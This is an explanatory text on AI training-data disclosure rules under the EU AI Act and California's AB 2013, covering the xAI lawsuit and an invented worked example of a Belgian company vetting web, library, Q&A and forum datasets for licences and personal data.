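Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office can now fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's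 first requests for information*.

Providers have to use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). It covers the model, the data sources, and the handling of opt-outs and illegal content. Providers name the largest public datasets they used and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Small companies can instead name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Commercially licensed data needs less detail, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template*.

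The size field is especially vague. Providers choose one of three bands for text, and the top band covers anything of 10 trillion tokens or more. Maynard, who compares the filings on a personal website, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same band as SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters.

Large developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for the GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral 3 models. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from the six leading developers they checked. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as a public summary.

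Blankvoort and colleagues scored all five documents against up to 242 criteria. The Swiss Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. The scores measure how clearly and fully a provider filled in the form, which can differ from how much a reader learns. For example, Bria AI got 95% for usefulness, but its summary describes training only on licensed data, and the template requires little detail about such data.

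Compliance had improved by the time enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covers summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, though the lab had great difficulty finding some of them. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The count of 20 missing summaries depends on the lab's judgement of which models need one and may include some that exist but are hard to find.

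A company that builds a product on another provider's model can ask for more than the public summary, because the AI Act also requires the provider to give such companies documentation on the type and origin of the training data. Most open-source models are exempt. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for these companies.

#### California's AB 2013

California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own website. The law lists 12 topics, including:

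- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- whether it includes personal information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and why.

The duty applies to systems released since 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. It covers companies of any size. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may also cover companies that materially modify another developer's model.

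The first disclosures were brief. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. OpenAI's document covers its systems together and lists broad sources such as public data, data from partners and synthetic data. The disclosures were brief partly because legislators changed the bill's wording from "a description" to "a high-level summary" after industry objections.

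Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to reveal trade secrets. The state says the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the state on the grounds that people need such information to make informed choices.

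In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction normally requires showing that a win is likely. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

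#### What a downstream developer still can't learn

Both laws require descriptions of data rather than access to it. Shen and colleagues point out that checking whether a particular document is in a model's training data would require at least a search tool that returns yes or no. Outsiders are also unlikely to be able to verify a summary by testing the model, because a model can memorise text without readily reproducing it.

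Neither disclosure has to include the licence on each document, the evidence for that licence or the contract terms attached to a copy. Developers also don't have to list the categories of PII they searched for or the share they missed. Someone who reads that a developer "reduced personal information" can't tell whether the developer removed card numbers, email addresses or medical histories.

California asks developers whether a corpus contains personal information, but it uses the definition in the state's privacy law, which excludes "publicly available" information. A developer might therefore answer "no" for a corpus with thousands of private phone numbers from public web pages.

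Downstream developers can still use the disclosures to investigate a corpus. If an EU summary names a dataset, they can look up audits of it, and if the summary gives a collection period, they can narrow their search for old licence pages and robots.txt files.

### A worked decision

In an invented example, a company in Ghent plans to train a model from scratch in Belgium to help heating engineers repair old boilers, and to sell access to it in the EU and California. It has already downloaded four sources, and its reviewer fills in a record for each.

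| Field | Web corpus | Library scans | Question-and-answer set | Forum dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Common Crawl; every page address kept | 40,000 engineering books from a US university library | Unknown; the uploader has not replied | A file-sharing site; the forum is still online |
| Date collected | 2019–2025, stored for each page; downloaded May 2026 | Scanned 2008–2012; downloaded May 2026 | Unknown; downloaded May 2026 | Unknown; last post June 2021; downloaded May 2026 |
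| Declared licence | ODC-By for the collection; documents not stated | Public domain in the US | MIT | None |
| Who declared it | Compiler | Library | Uploader | Not applicable |
| Evidence | Dataset page; each site's opt-out signals | Catalogue records; death dates not checked | Label only; no licence file or named owner | Forum's terms, which ban automated copying |
| Access terms | ODC-By and Common Crawl's terms | Non-commercial use only; no redistribution | The hosting site's terms | Not checked |
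| Jurisdiction | Belgium; general mining exception | Belgium; life plus 70 years | Belgium; no exception established | Belgium; no exception established |
| PII categories | Email addresses, phone, card and identity numbers | Not checked | Email addresses, phone numbers | Email, home and IP addresses, phone numbers |
| Method | Patterns, then a small classifier | Not applicable | Patterns | Same detector as the web corpus, and a manual sample |
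| Measured error | 91% recall on 400 planted items; 86% precision on 200 matches | Not applicable | Not checked | 90% recall on 84 posts with contact details |
| Treatment | Masked | None | None | None |
| Decision | Treat, then use | Seek permission | Exclude | Exclude |

#### The web corpus

The ODC-By licence covers only the rights in the collection. For the documents, the company relies on the EU's general exception for text and data mining, so it has to remove pages whose owners have opted out. Removing them cuts the corpus by 5%, from 2.1 trillion tokens to about 2 trillion.

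Masking should hide about 91% of the contact details and identity numbers, if real items are as easy to find as the planted ones. The company also drops patient forums and court-record sites, because its detector can't find health or criminal information. It documents why it has a legitimate interest in processing the remaining personal data and gives people a way to object. These steps make it reasonable to use the corpus, but republishing it would need a separate legal basis.

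#### The library scans

A paid product is clearly commercial, and the company accepted the library's terms when it downloaded the books. The company is still bound by those terms even though the books are labelled public domain, so it should write to the library before training on them.

The request should cover the sale of the model, the use of its weights after any agreement ends, and whether the model may quote short passages. Even if the library agrees, the company has to check when the authors died, because a book from 1925 may still be in copyright in Belgium.

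The company doesn't need to delay the main training run while it waits. At roughly 100,000 tokens a book, the scans would supply about 4 billion tokens, which it could add in a later stage of training. If the library refuses, the company can buy and scan the few dozen most useful manuals itself, after checking their copyright.

#### The MIT-labelled dataset

The MIT label gives little assurance that the answers can be reused, because nobody has identified who wrote them. The reviewer searched for the text of 50 answers and found that 12 matched passages in boiler manufacturers' manuals. The uploader probably had no right to license those passages.

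The company can't rely on the mining exception instead. It would have to show that it had lawful access to the text and that the rights holders had not opted out, which is impractical without knowing where most of the text came from. The dataset's 300,000 short answers are a tiny part of the training data, so the company loses little by excluding them. It could pay heating engineers to write a few thousand better ones.

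This decision would be less clear-cut if the uploader convincingly explained how they wrote the answers and agreed to put a name on the licence. The reviewer should therefore record the reason for the exclusion so that a colleague can reopen the case.

#### The forum dump

The forum's engineers discuss the faults that the company's customers will ask about, so this is the hardest source to give up. But the file includes members' registration email addresses and IP addresses, which the forum never displayed publicly, so it probably came from a security breach or from someone inside the organisation.

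Masking wouldn't solve that problem, and it would leave a lot of personal information behind. Reviewers read 1,000 of the 1.2 million posts and found contact details in 84, which suggests about 100,000 such posts overall. The detector missed 8 of those 84, so at that rate it would miss contact details in roughly 9,600 posts.

The company should exclude the dump and delete its copy, then ask the forum's operator for a new export of the public posts. The operator would need the right to license its members' posts, and members should hear about the plan and be able to object. Many of the posts name a customer's street, so the new export would still need to be searched for home addresses.

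#### The company's own disclosure

The company also has to work out which disclosures it must make. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²², arithmetic operations. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model, so the company probably doesn't have to publish an EU summary. California's law has no such threshold, so the company has to post a summary before it offers the model there. It can fill in most of that summary from its record.

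### Keeping the record up to date

Each version of a corpus needs its own number, date and list of changes, and each model needs a record of the corpus version it was trained on. Without that record, a team that discovers a bad source can't tell which models it affects. Disclosure law also requires updates. California requires new documentation before each substantial modification of a system, and the EU template has a field for the summary's version and links to earlier ones.

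#### Removal requests

When a team deletes material after a valid removal request, it should add the deletion to the corpus's list of changes and note which models it had already trained on that material. It also has to deal with older versions of the corpus that still contain the material.

Deleting old versions of a corpus makes it harder to prove later what a model was trained on. A manifest listing each document's address, capture date and hash (a short code computed from the contents) can preserve most of that evidence without the text. This also suits the EU's general mining exception, which limits how long copies may be kept. An address or hash may relate to a person, so the team should restrict access to the manifest and remove details it no longer needs.

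#### Changed rules and licences

Kocur's method for updating content filters would also work for rights. The software records each rejected document together with the filter settings that excluded it. When Kocur tightens a filter, the software rechecks the documents already in the corpus, and when Kocur loosens one, it rechecks the documents that the old rule had excluded. A team could recheck documents in the same way after a court ruling on share-alike text or a change in the copyright term.

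If a website replaces its CC BY licence with "all rights reserved", the team should record the date of the change. The copy the team already holds normally stays under CC BY, but the team can't assume that the old licence covers articles published afterwards. If a site adds an opt-out from text mining, the team should record the date when the opt-out first appeared and leave the site's pages out of new copies and training runs.

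Unlike a Creative Commons licence, a contract can expire after a set number of years. If the library in Ghent's example grants permission for three years, the record should include the expiry date, the models trained on the books, and whether the company may keep selling those models afterwards.
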